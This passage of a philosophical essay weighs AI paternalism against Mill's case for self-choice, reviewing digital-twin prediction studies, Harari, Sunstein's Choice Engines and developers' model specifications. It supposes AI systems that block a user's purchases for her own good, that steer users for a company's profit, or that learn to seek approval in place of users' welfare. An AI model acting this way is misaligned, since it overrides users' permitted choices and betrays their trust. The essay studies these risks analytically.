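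The twins got 65.7 per cent of the answers right, compared with about 30 per cent for random guessing. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own first answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so Park and colleagues divide the twins' figure by this one, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.83. Twins that also had the person's answers to other survey questions reached 0.86. Twins with only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.74, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on knowing anything more about the person.

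Some of the rest took little insight into anyone's mind. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, the model could infer that she had no supervisor at work. The model also needed little of the interview, since deleting four-fifths of it lowered the score only from 0.83 to 0.79.

The participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much to share or whether to trust another player. In these games the normalised score, based on correlations, was 0.66 for the interview twins and 0.48 for the demographic ones, but the differences between types of twin could have been due to chance. The games are the part of the study most like the teacher's decision, because people had something to lose by their choices. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for studying AI copies of people, calls Park's result the strongest evidence of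 its kind but points out its narrow scope. The study compared recorded answers and did not ask people close to the participants whether the twins were convincing, or follow anyone for long.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave twins a harder test. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and compared each person's responses with their twin's on 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so on a seven-point scale, a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 got 0.83.

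| What the answers drew on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The model and the person's 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding the 500 answers to the fourteen demographic facts did not measurably improve accuracy, but it raised the correlation slightly. Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between people's height and their intelligence.

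### Why the results differ

Accuracy can be high even when a machine has no information about any particular person. Suppose half of a group rate their jobs 5 out of 7 and the other half rate them 6. A machine that predicts 5 for everyone has an average accuracy of about 0.92 by Peng's method, even though its predictions don't distinguish between any two people.

Correlations can also mislead, depending on what researchers compare. Peng and colleagues explain that Park's team compared each person's answers with the twin's across many questions, while their own study compared answers across many people, one question at a time. If a researcher asks a woman how much she would enjoy a holiday, a pay rise and having a tooth out, a machine can predict her answers fairly well from what people in general enjoy. To find out whether it can predict that she in particular dreads holidays, the researcher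 has to ask many people about holidays and check whether the machine's predictions distinguish her from the others.

Peng's correlations are the most useful numbers in this research for assessing Mill's general-rule premise. Adding a person's 500 answers raised the correlation only from 0.15 to 0.20, which suggests that the digital twins still relied mostly on presumptions about people in general.

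The kind of question affects the results at least as much as the choice of measure. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used three open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, to build twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. They withheld 183 of the survey questions and had the twins answer them. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent. The best correlation was 0.59, calculated across people for each question, as Peng's team had done.

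Those were the best results from sixty ways of building the twins, but that can hardly explain a correlation three times as high as Peng's. A more likely reason is that the withheld questions came from the same survey as the data. A person's answers about her job and household probably reveal a lot about her other answers on those subjects, but they reveal much less about whether she would let an algorithm screen her job application. A machine may therefore predict a person's choices well on subjects its data covers and poorly on new ones, and the big decisions in a life often involve new ones. For example, the teacher's twenty years of messages would contain a lot about teaching but very little about vines.

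Digital twins also tend to make fewer reasoning errors than the people they imitate. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested twins built on several models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma, on puzzles psychologists use to show errors in human reasoning. In one, people decide whether to accept a hypothetical vaccine that carries its own risk. About 45 per cent typically refuse it, which psychologists attribute to a tendency to mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. Twins built on five of the models refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. A paternalist most needs to know when someone is about to make a mistake, and these twins would have failed to predict most of the refusals.

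Zhang and Ma also used data from several stages of the Covid pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening at the time did not consistently improve their predictions. Forecasting regret requires predicting how someone will change, so a twin that is insensitive to time would be badly suited to it.

### Choosing between whole lives

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the teacher's sort of question. Americans read pairs of short biographies of imaginary people, covering their work, income, family, hobbies and death, and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, chose between the same pairs, answering as people in general would.

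GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people's choices had a correlation of only 0.22, which means they agreed about 61 per cent of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model picked the life most people preferred in 86 to 92 per cent of the pairs.

The model could do this without knowing anything about the person. Suppose 70 per cent of people would rather be a nurse who dies at eighty-five than a lawyer who dies at sixty-five. A machine that always names the popular choice will be right for 70 per cent of people. A randomly chosen neighbour will agree with a randomly chosen person only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), because the neighbour is sometimes in the minority. GPT-5.4's advantage could come from an excellent general presumption, without any insight into individuals. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot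 establish whether a model can reveal a particular person's preferences.

### What a fair test would look like

Nearly all these studies score a machine by how well its answers match what people say about themselves. If the teacher wrongly says she would be happier with a vineyard, a twin has to give the same answer to get a perfect score, and a machine that gave the right answer would score lower. The same problem affects the patient preference predictors that researchers have tested in medicine. This method can show that a machine matches a person's account of herself, but not that it knows her interests better than she does.

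To show that, researchers would need a result that neither the person nor the machine can settle in advance, such as how satisfied she turns out to be. A fair test could go like this:

1. Recruit several thousand people who are about to change jobs, move house or have an optional operation, and give the machine whatever records they agree to share.
2. Ask each person how satisfied they expect to be after one year and three years, and how likely they are to regret the decision. Get the same forecasts from the machine and from a close friend.
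3. Show the machine's forecasts to half of the people, chosen at random, and keep the rest sealed.
4. Ask everyone how satisfied they are when the time comes, without reminding them of any forecast.
5. Compare the errors of the machine, the person and the friend. Compare them also with a simple rule that predicts, for each person, the average result among people who made the same choice.

Peng's results are the reason for including the simple rule. A machine might beat people's own forecasts only because it uses information about how such moves usually turn out, which people could look up themselves. Gilbert's speed-dating experiment suggests that even one other person's report would improve their forecasts.

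Researchers could score each forecast of regret by squaring its distance from what happened, counting regret as 1 and no regret as 0. The teacher's system estimates her chance of regret at five to one, or 0.83. Suppose she estimates it at 0.2. If she regrets buying the vineyard, the system's error is 0.03 and hers is 0.64. If she doesn't, the system's error is 0.69 and hers is 0.04. One vineyard would prove very little, but an average over thousands of decisions would show which forecasts are better.

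The half who see the machine's forecasts matter most for the argument about force, because anyone who would overrule the teacher needs to know how often the machine is right about people who have heard its forecast and still disagree. It may be right about them less often than it is overall.

Even this test would cover only the lives people went on to lead. To learn whether the teacher would have been happier keeping her flat, researchers would need cases decided by chance, such as a lottery for places on an oversubscribed training course. The machine could forecast how each applicant would fare with and without a place. No applicant would live both lives, but researchers could check whether those forecast to benefit most did gain the most from winning. The test would also rely on each person's later judgment of how things turned out. Mill could accept that, since he trusted judgment based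 on present experience, but it wouldn't help with someone whose values had changed.

None of the studies of personality, twins or life stories compared a machine's forecasts of later satisfaction with people's own. The closest study is probably the MIT Media Lab's *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, in which four language models estimated the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models picked up broad influences such as income and health, but did worse in countries that their training data covered thinly, partly because they relied on superficial similarities in wording. They estimated how satisfied people already said they were, so this study also tested how well machines match people's own reports. The teacher's system is supposed to have forecast her regrets better than she did for several years, and none of these studies shows that a real system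 can do that.

### Being predicted

Half of the forecasts in a fair test have to stay sealed because people may behave differently once they know a machine has predicted their behavior. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether they do in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

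Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Naito and Shirado told them that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Their choice could not change what was inside, so taking both boxes would always earn them $1 more than taking only Box B.

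Even so, 41 per cent took only Box B and gave up the certain dollar, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In a larger study the figures were 42 to 45 per cent with an AI and about 15 per cent with a random process. Anyone who took only Box B lost $1 out of a possible $4 if it was full, and the entire $1 available if it was empty. Although the AI had in fact predicted nothing, average earnings across the two studies fell by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent, depending on what it was supposed to have predicted.

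Some philosophers would defend leaving the dollar. If the AI predicts reliably, people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, and people who take both usually find it empty. If the AI is right with probability *r*, someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what it predicted can expect 3*r* dollars from taking Box B alone and 4 − 3*r* from taking both. Box B alone is the better choice only if *r* is above two-thirds. On average, participants in the larger study thought the AI was right about 62 per cent of the time, though Naito and Shirado had told them nothing about its record. At that figure, even this reasoning favours taking both boxes, with an expected return of about $2.14, against $1.86 for Box B alone.

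Predictions by human experts can have the same effect. In a further study with imaginary scenarios, such as a job interview, participants made the equivalent choice 27 per cent of the time when an AI had made a prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when nobody had. The sums of money were also tiny. But the experiments show that telling people their behaviour has been predicted can change it, even when they aren't told what the prediction is.

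They also resemble the teacher's situation more than they seem to. In Newcomb's problem, what a person can get depends on what the machine has predicted about her. The same is true if her bank releases money only when an AI predicts she will be glad she spent it. A customer who understood this would have a reason to act like someone whose requests get approved. She might stop complaining to her sister about work, or put off looking at farms, and the system would then be learning from behavior meant to influence it.

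A prediction can help make itself true. In the last of the experiments, people made the same choice five times and saw the result each time. For half of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes. These people found Box B empty every time, and more of them began to take the certain dollar as well. Over the five rounds, the accuracy of the AI's predictions across both groups rose from 51 to 59 per cent, although the predictions never changed. If the teacher is told by her system every spring that she will regret something, some of her regret may come from having been told, and the system's record would then partly measure its influence over her.

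### How far a superintelligence could go

The modest scores of today's twins are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. Several results suggest that the data contain more than the models extract. In the test on kidney patients, a small network learned from twenty of a person's decisions what language models had missed. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins became better at telling people apart when the models reasoned before answering. Of the sixteen reasoning errors Zhang and Ma looked for, the newest DeepSeek model reproduced eleven and two earlier versions reproduced seven. However, Park and colleagues got much the same accuracy when they reran part of their test on newer OpenAI models. But their twins were based on two-hour interviews, which contain far less material than twenty years of someone's messages.

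The inconsistency of people's own answers may be a more lasting limit. Park's participants contradicted about a fifth of what they had said two weeks earlier. Park and colleagues call participants' consistency the practical ceiling for predicting their responses, but a good enough machine could exceed it. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question nine times out of ten and no the tenth time, through tiredness or carelessness. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A machine that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy (accuracy divided by consistency) of about 1.1. The machine predicts her next answer better than her last answer does, because her last answer might have been the occasional no.

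A superintelligence that knew how a survey respondent had slept might predict some of her odd answers, but it wouldn't necessarily know better what is good for her. If she rates financial security 6 out of 7 when rested and 3 when tired, knowing which answer she will give on a given day doesn't show which rating she should plan her life by.

As with choice blindness, people may have settled values and report them carelessly, or they may have none to report. If the teacher has a settled view of how much security matters to her, a superintelligence could average out the noise in her answers and know that view more accurately than any single answer shows it. If she has no settled view, it could predict all her answers correctly and still find no stable preference behind them. Asking her again after she has had time to think might show which is true, as long as nobody has told her what she is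 predicted to say.

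## The claim that AI ends the case for choosing for oneself, 2016 to 2026

The study of Facebook Likes reached many more readers through *Homo Deus* (2016), in which the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted that people would let algorithms make their most important decisions. He thought this would bring down liberalism, by which he meant a society that respects and prizes individual choice. His argument goes roughly like this:

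1. Liberal societies leave decisions to individuals because they assume that nobody else can know what a person feels and wants as well as she does.
2. Feelings are biochemical processes, which an outsider with the right instruments can measure.
3. With enough data and computing power, an algorithm will therefore know her better than she knows herself.
4. She will find that its recommendations work out better than her own choices, and will follow them.
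5. Authority will pass from individuals to algorithms, and liberal societies will have lost their reason for leaving decisions to individuals.

The argument depends on Mill's knowledge premise being the whole basis of freedom. Even if an algorithm knew the teacher perfectly, Mill's care premise and his fear of abused power would still give a liberal society reasons to leave the vineyard decision to her.

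In a Nautilus interview, *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari explains the step about measuring feelings. A system that monitored a man's heart, brain and blood pressure might put his anger at 6.8 out of 10 while he insisted he wasn't angry. It would then know something about him that he didn't. But a teacher's system that measured her anger at her headmaster would still have to work out whether the anger was a good reason to leave teaching.

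Harari told Nautilus that an algorithm's recommendations don't have to be perfect and "just have to be better, on average, than human beings". An algorithm could meet this low standard and still be a worse judge than some people. Suppose half of all people choose well 55 per cent of the time and the other half 85 per cent, for an average of 70. If everyone followed an algorithm that chooses well 75 per cent of the time, there would be fewer bad choices overall, but the better choosers' success rate would fall by 10 points. For them, the algorithm would be an example of Mill's point that a general rule may not fit the individual case.

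Harari's clearest case for handing over a decision is driving. More than a million people die on the roads each year, almost always because somebody made a mistake, and he thinks computer drivers might prevent 90 per cent of those deaths. Passengers agree that they want to arrive alive, but people agree much less about what they want from a husband. In an example from *Homo Deus*, a woman asks Google whether to choose John or Paul. Google recommends John, with an 87 per cent chance that she will be more satisfied with him in the long run. It adds that she gives looks a weight of 35 per cent, although they have only a 14 per cent effect on the long-term success of relationships.

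Google's figure shows that she is mistaken about looks only if she wants long-term success. If she would rather have five years with handsome Paul than forty with John, she has made no mistake. Harari predicted that people would let algorithms make such choices, but he didn't recommend it. In the interview, he said it would be a bad idea to let algorithms make decisions such as whom to marry and where to live.

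### First's reply

Daniel First answered Harari in *Will big data algorithms dismantle the foundations of liberalism?*, an essay in *AI & Society*. He argued that people would not let algorithms decide for them, because they have no reason to trust products built by for-profit companies. He also thought nobody could build algorithms for most life decisions, since the facts that matter are particular to each person's situation. Even if computers could make many of our decisions, he argued, liberalism would survive. He expected people to use algorithms as aids that would show them the most relevant options and point out things they might have missed.

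The claim about trust now looks wrong as a forecast. More than a billion people use AI systems such as chatbots each month, and most people in the British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice. First's reason for distrust has held up better. Companies still build the systems and want a profit, and most users can't check whether the profit motive affects the advice they get.

His claim that life decisions are too particular to model is partly right. A recommendation algorithm of the kind First had in mind needs records of many people who faced the same choice, and nobody has records of thousands of schoolteachers who swapped a flat for a vineyard. Language models can advise the teacher without such records, because she can describe her situation in her own words. But that doesn't make the advice good, and researchers have not yet shown that a machine can predict people's later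 satisfaction better than those people can themselves.

First was also right that a liberal society can survive people taking an algorithm's advice, much as it has survived advice from priests and astrologers. Harari had further predicted that governments would take away the right to decide. In his example, if Google knew where a child would flourish, there would be no reason to let a fallible parent choose the school. This is a poor test of Mill's argument, because the parent isn't choosing for herself, and Mill thought the state should compel parents to educate their children. So far, no democracy has given an algorithm power over adults' careers or marriages.

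### Sunstein's Choice Engines

Cass Sunstein thinks AI can make up for much of what people don't know about their own choices without taking the choices away. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and *Brave new world?* (2025), he proposes Choice Engines. A person tells the engine about herself and her tastes, and it recommends one or more options. With AI, it could also account for facts she doesn't know and for biases that lead her to make choices that leave her worse off later. Sunstein imagines governments authorising such engines or even requiring them.

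Sunstein begins with the problem of measures that treat everyone alike. In a July 2024 draft of *Brave new world?*, he cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it, even though the labels are meant in large part to help those who struggle. In some populations, the labels may only make these people sad and ashamed.

An average effect can hide whether information helped the people who needed it. Suppose a restaurant adds calorie labels, and 80 of its 100 customers, who already eat sensibly, each order 50 fewer calories. The other 20 overeat as before. Average consumption falls by 40 calories, but nobody who needed help got any. People also differ in whether they want the information. Some would pay to stop receiving reports on their home energy use, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a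 dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein reads both Mill and Hayek as basing the case for freedom of choice on what individuals know and outsiders don't. Personalised advice weakens that argument by changing what outsiders can know. A calorie label is a good example of what Mill called a general presumption. A Choice Engine could instead show the calorie count to a customer who would use it, offer a different kind of help to one who would only feel ashamed, and leave a third alone.

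How personal the advice is depends on the engine. If a shopper asks for a laptop under $1,200 and three pounds that runs for eight hours, the engine can apply her own requirements. But Sunstein also describes engines that work out what people with certain characteristics typically prefer, and these still use presumptions, though about smaller groups. He tried ChatGPT as a Choice Engine by telling it that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs. It suggested eight breeds, including his favourite, the Labrador. He reports that the list matched his tastes almost perfectly, but a list of eight popular large breeds would probably please most people who like large dogs.

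Choice Engines can be more or less paternalistic. Sunstein's main example is a pension scheme. An engine that only lists suitable plans isn't paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might ask an employee to confirm that she wants a plan with high fees, and make her click several times to get it. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan or make it very hard to choose. On this scale, the teacher's system would be moderately paternalistic if it asked her twice about the vineyard and highly paternalistic if it blocked the payment.

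Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom to reject a Choice Engine's advice, even when they are likely to harm their future selves. The reason he gives in all these papers is that different people care about different things. This is a good reason while engines know people only roughly, but, like Mill's argument, it would no longer hold if an engine knew exactly what each person cared about. Sunstein would then have to rely on autonomy and dignity, which he also says engines should respect, or on the danger of giving anyone so much power.

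Sunstein warns that a pension provider could build an engine that steers employees into plans with high fees, and that a well-meaning designer might know too little. Engines could also deceive or manipulate people, and AI might have biases, including some that humans don't share and nobody can anticipate. He says that illiberal AI "is not merely imaginable; it is in place" and calls for legal safeguards.

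Sunstein also suggests that engines might take account of costs people impose on others, such as pollution. There may be good reasons to do so, but they aren't paternalistic. If an engine labels a car "Best For You" partly because it is better for everybody else, the buyer will misunderstand the advice, and better knowledge of her won't remove that risk. She should know that she is making a sacrifice for cleaner air, even if she might have agreed to it.

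### Who decides what counts as a bias?

*Brave New Nudge*, from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, is a sharp reply to *Liberal AI*. It accepts that Choice Engines might work as Sunstein hopes. It quotes his remark that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and complains that he then addresses only the epistemic argument. It also argues that people who stop exercising their judgment will lose it, an objection that applies even if the engine knows best.

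The Cosmos Institute's objection about knowledge concerns the standard that Sunstein's engines apply. The engines steer people toward what they would choose with adequate information and no behavioural biases, which requires separating a person's biases from her preferences. A man who spends his whole bonus on a holiday may lack self-control, or he may care more about this summer than about his seventies. The Institute argues that the engine has to decide which is true, so it sets the standard by which it finds him mistaken, and what he "really wants" becomes something the system has constructed.

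Sunstein imagines a fuel-efficient car that costs $800 more than the alternative and saves $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who refuses it may suffer from present bias, which means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. The table shows how impatient she would have to be for refusing to make financial sense, assuming equal savings at the end of each year. It adds smaller savings for comparison.

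| Fuel savings over ten years | Savings each year | Refusing makes sense if she discounts future money by more than |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $100 | about 4% a year |
| $2,000 | $200 | about 21% a year |
| $4,000 | $400 | about 49% a year |
| $8,000 | $800 | about 100% a year |

In the bottom row, a dollar next year would have to be worth only about fifty cents to her today. Few people would defend that if they saw the figures, so she has probably either made a mistake or found something else wrong with the car. In the top row, refusing is sensible for many people. The $2,000 case is harder. If she would have to borrow the $800 on a credit card at 25 per cent interest, she is right to refuse, and an engine with data on her debts could work that out. If she has no debts and is simply impatient, the engine has to treat her impatience either as a bias to correct or as a preference to serve.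 Her bank statements can show how impatient she is, but not whether she is *too* impatient. Rizzo and Whitman made this objection to human paternalists.

Sunstein can partly answer this objection, because people often set the standard themselves, and the Cosmos Institute is wrong that the engine *necessarily* sets it. The institute's essay opens with someone who eats sensibly all day and "fall[s] apart at 10pm". If she has asked for help with her late-night eating, she has already said which of her choices she regards as lapses. False beliefs are also easy to classify. A buyer who thinks petrol costs half what it does would want to know the real price, and correcting her requires no opinion about how patient she should be. Even where the engine sets the standard, it hasn't necessarily made up the answer. On Railton's theory, what a person's informed self would want for her is a fact that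 an engine could get right or wrong.

For the remaining people, who haven't taken sides and whose informed selves might disagree, Sunstein could require the engine to ask. It might show the impatient buyer one ranking by price today and another by cost over ten years, and ask which matters more to her. This would meet the objection, because she would be setting the standard. But the engine would then be informing her, no longer correcting her biases. Mill allowed that kind of help, so Sunstein would have given up the more ambitious part of his proposal in exactly the cases where people dispute it.

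The right to opt out doesn't solve the problem by itself. A buyer can reject the car that an engine labels "Best For You", but she can't object to the discount rate it used if nobody has shown it to her. In Harari's example, Google tells the woman that it cut the weight of looks from 35 per cent to 14, so she can dispute the change. If it had corrected for her supposed bias without telling her, she would have seen only its recommendation of John.

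The Cosmos Institute also expects the engine's standard to replace the person's own over time, and calls this "constitutional drift". When a person accepts a recommendation, it affects what she wants next, and the engine learns from that. After many rounds, she and the engine agree about nearly everything, and she feels that she has become better at knowing her own mind.

Agreement would look the same if the engine had simply learned her tastes. The essay offers no evidence that Choice Engines cause such drift, since the studies it cites measure how people perform with and without AI help, or how well they judge that performance. Researchers could test for it by letting randomly chosen users make some of their decisions without recommendations for a year, then comparing how far each group's preferences had moved. If the users who kept all their recommendations had moved much further, and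 toward what the engine had recommended, then the engine's record would have improved partly because it had changed what they wanted.

### Flourishing by consent

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on making AI behave as people intend has focused on preventing harm, and that developers should also build systems that actively help people flourish. They take flourishing to include health, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close relationships, in proportions that vary from person to person. The team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

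A user will sometimes ask a system with this aim for something that is bad for her. Laukkonen and colleagues want the system neither simply to satisfy every preference nor to push her toward a fixed idea of the good life. Their solution depends on who chooses the goal. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help bring her actions into line with her own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. A user who prefers a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one.

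Letting an AI guide one's choices works well when the goal is specific. A smoker who tells an AI not to buy him cigarettes has already decided what counts as a lapse. It works less well when a user asks a system to support her "long-term development", because she leaves it to decide which of her habits are failings. Similarly, a teacher who asks a system to look after her finances might mean that it should pay her bills on time, while the system might interpret the request as an instruction to stop her from spending money on vineyards.

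### What developers tell their models

Large AI companies have had to write rules for these conflicts. Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a document by Askell, Carlsmith and many others that sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from them. It tells Claude to respect users' right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. Claude should also give weight to a user's long-term flourishing, though "without being paternalistic or dishonest". It should avoid lecturing people who haven't asked for moral guidance or being condescending about their ability to make informed decisions.

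These rules suggest that Claude should tell the teacher plainly about the forecast of regret and then make the payment. Claude should also not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even if someone asks it to. That rule is more naturally read as being about disasters than about the risk that the teacher may never get her flat back. If it covered every risky purchase adults make with their own money, they would have little right left to decide about their own lives.

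Under the constitution, users may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", a test from the philosophy of well-being. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just supply it, but a user who has said she wants to improve her skills needs a different kind of help. Both examples are easy because the person's own wishes settle them. Where a user hasn't said what she wants, Claude has to predict what she would endorse. Carlsmith had argued in his own essay on idealised values that such hypothetical judgments don't always have a single answer. The constitution partly allows for this by telling Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

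OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025), which it revises often. In the October 2025 version, the company aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It ranks instructions by authority, with a few fixed rules at the top, followed by OpenAI's other rules, the instructions of developers who build products on its models, and then those of users. At the bottom are guidelines, which a user can override without saying so, for example by asking for a realistic pirate who swears. OpenAI puts as many of its own instructions as possible at this level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly calls for models that help users make their own best decisions and don't steer them with an agenda.

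Some rules nevertheless protect users whether or not they want protection. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a section, "Respect real-world ties", which the company added in October 2025. It discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Because the rule is fixed, a lonely man who wants a chatbot to be his only friend can't switch it off. The rule is mild and probably wise, but it is paternalistic in Groll's sense if OpenAI limits the service mainly for the man's own good and without his agreement. Anthropic wants Claude to support such a user while showing that it cares about his having other people to turn to.

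OpenAI is openly paternalistic toward teenagers. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* commits the company to putting their safety first, "even when it may conflict with other goals". Mill also allowed paternalism toward people who are not yet adults. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a later revision of the rules, dated 29 October 2026, with clearer guidance on five core values, human intent, oversight, memory and personalisation.

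The rules closest to the teacher's case cover assistants that can act as well as talk. In September 2025, OpenAI added the principle that an assistant should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and should avoid irreversible steps where it can. A system the teacher had authorised to manage her account could therefore suggest that she work a harvest first, but it would exceed those limits if it began blocking purchases for her own good.

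The teacher has less protection if the idea comes from her bank. Under the October 2025 rules, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and OpenAI gives developers wide latitude because it expects overly restrictive ones to lose customers to competitors. If the bank built its assistant on an OpenAI model and told it to refuse payments that customers would probably regret, she could not overrule that instruction by telling the assistant the money was hers. She could move her account to another bank, unless the other banks had bought the same forecasts and reached the same conclusion about her.

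## Whether a superintelligence would care, and how people could check, 1989 to 2026

A bank that knew which purchases the teacher would regret could use that knowledge to protect her or to offer her a loan in the week she was least likely to refuse it. So better forecasts don't refute Mill's care premise, which is that no outsider is as concerned for a person's well-being as that person is.

People can understand someone's interests without caring about them, or care without understanding them. A con man may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do. Some of Grossmann's outsiders knew that a chooser wanted the lottery ticket and imposed the safe €15 anyway. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill described the opposite failing. He believed that Parliament had no general wish to sacrifice working people to the rich, but doubted that its members ever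 looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". Even if a superintelligence saw the vineyard as the teacher does, it might not want her to be happy there.

Nick Bostrom generalises the point in his orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that a being who fully understood why suffering is bad would want to prevent it. That may be true of some minds, but the teacher would need evidence that her system was one of them.

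Caring, in the sense that matters here, doesn't require feelings. A system cares about the teacher if it reliably treats her good as an aim, even when nobody is watching and something else would pay better. The more an outsider knows, the more depends on this. Suppose it can tell which of two options is better for her with probability *k*. With probability *c* it is trying to give her that option, and otherwise it is trying to give her the worse one, because somebody profits from her mistake. Its chance of choosing well for her is then

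*ck* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *k*).

| Chance that it is on her side | It spots the better option 75% of the time | 95% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| 60% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 30% | 40% | 32% | 30% |

If an outsider always knows what is best for the teacher, the chance that it chooses well for her is the chance that it is on her side. If she chooses well 70 per cent of the time on her own, the outsider improves on her only if that chance is above 70 per cent. In the bottom row, extra knowledge makes things worse for her. Direct conflict is the worst case, though, and a system with other aims would often be indifferent to what she did with her flat.

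### The case for an AI that cares more than people do

Mill may have overrated how much people care about themselves. A woman of fifty can care little about how she will fare at eighty, and many people who would drive a neighbour to hospital put off their own medical appointments for months. Mill also concedes, by making an exception for "strong personal attachment", that another person's concern can come close to one's own.

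Even if the teacher's husband is devoted to her, he has needs that compete with hers. He might want her to keep the flat because he likes living in town. An AI built to serve her would have no use for the flat. It wouldn't get tired, envy her success or lose patience with stories about her headmaster, and it could give her its whole attention for decades. Mill thought a government's great disadvantage was its "inferior interest in the result", but an AI might be interested only in the result for her.

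In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", meaning that they want roughly what people would like them to want. Hubinger would probably choose the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, over those of a typical human, though it would be close. Hubinger was still very worried about future systems.

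The optimist's case relies on the phrase "built to serve her", but the builders may not have made what they intended. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and a model could learn to seek approval instead of the person's good. The companies also want revenue, which was First's reason for distrusting them. A system could also lack rival interests without caring about the teacher, as a pocket calculator does. She would lose her savings if the vines failed, which makes her vigilant. The system would lose nothing, so its makers would have to build in that vigilance.

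### How a novice can judge an expert

The teacher would have to judge the system while knowing less than it does about nearly everything. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders how a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks a similar question about a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree and has no opinion of her own that she trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts, signs of bias, and track records.

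A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth delivery less, because a witness can be coached to speak that way. A superintelligence would have an answer to every objection whichever side it took, so it could win an argument with the teacher and her accountant without giving them much reason to think it was right. They might learn more from two equally able systems arguing on opposite sides, as long as the systems weren't cooperating.

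Agreement among experts counts for less than it seems to if they aren't independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let *H* be the claim that the teacher would be better off keeping the flat. If advisers *X* and *Y* both assert it, their testimony multiplies the odds in favour of *H* by

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

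The left-hand fraction is the chance that *X* asserts *H* when *H* is true, divided by the chance that it does so when *H* is false. If those chances are 95 and 5 per cent, *X*'s assertion multiplies the odds of *H* by 19. Agreement from an equally reliable and fully independent *Y* multiplies them by 19 again, for a total of 361. But if *Y* is just as likely to agree with *X* when *H* is false as when it is true, the right-hand fraction is 1 and *Y* adds no evidence. A million copies of one AI system would therefore give the teacher no more evidence than the original. Rival companies' systems would be less alike, but if they learned from similar text by similar methods, they could share both their errors and their indifference to her.

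She could also rely on people whose job is to assess AI. METR, a group that evaluates advanced models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them. Human assessors of a superintelligence would also be closer to novices themselves.

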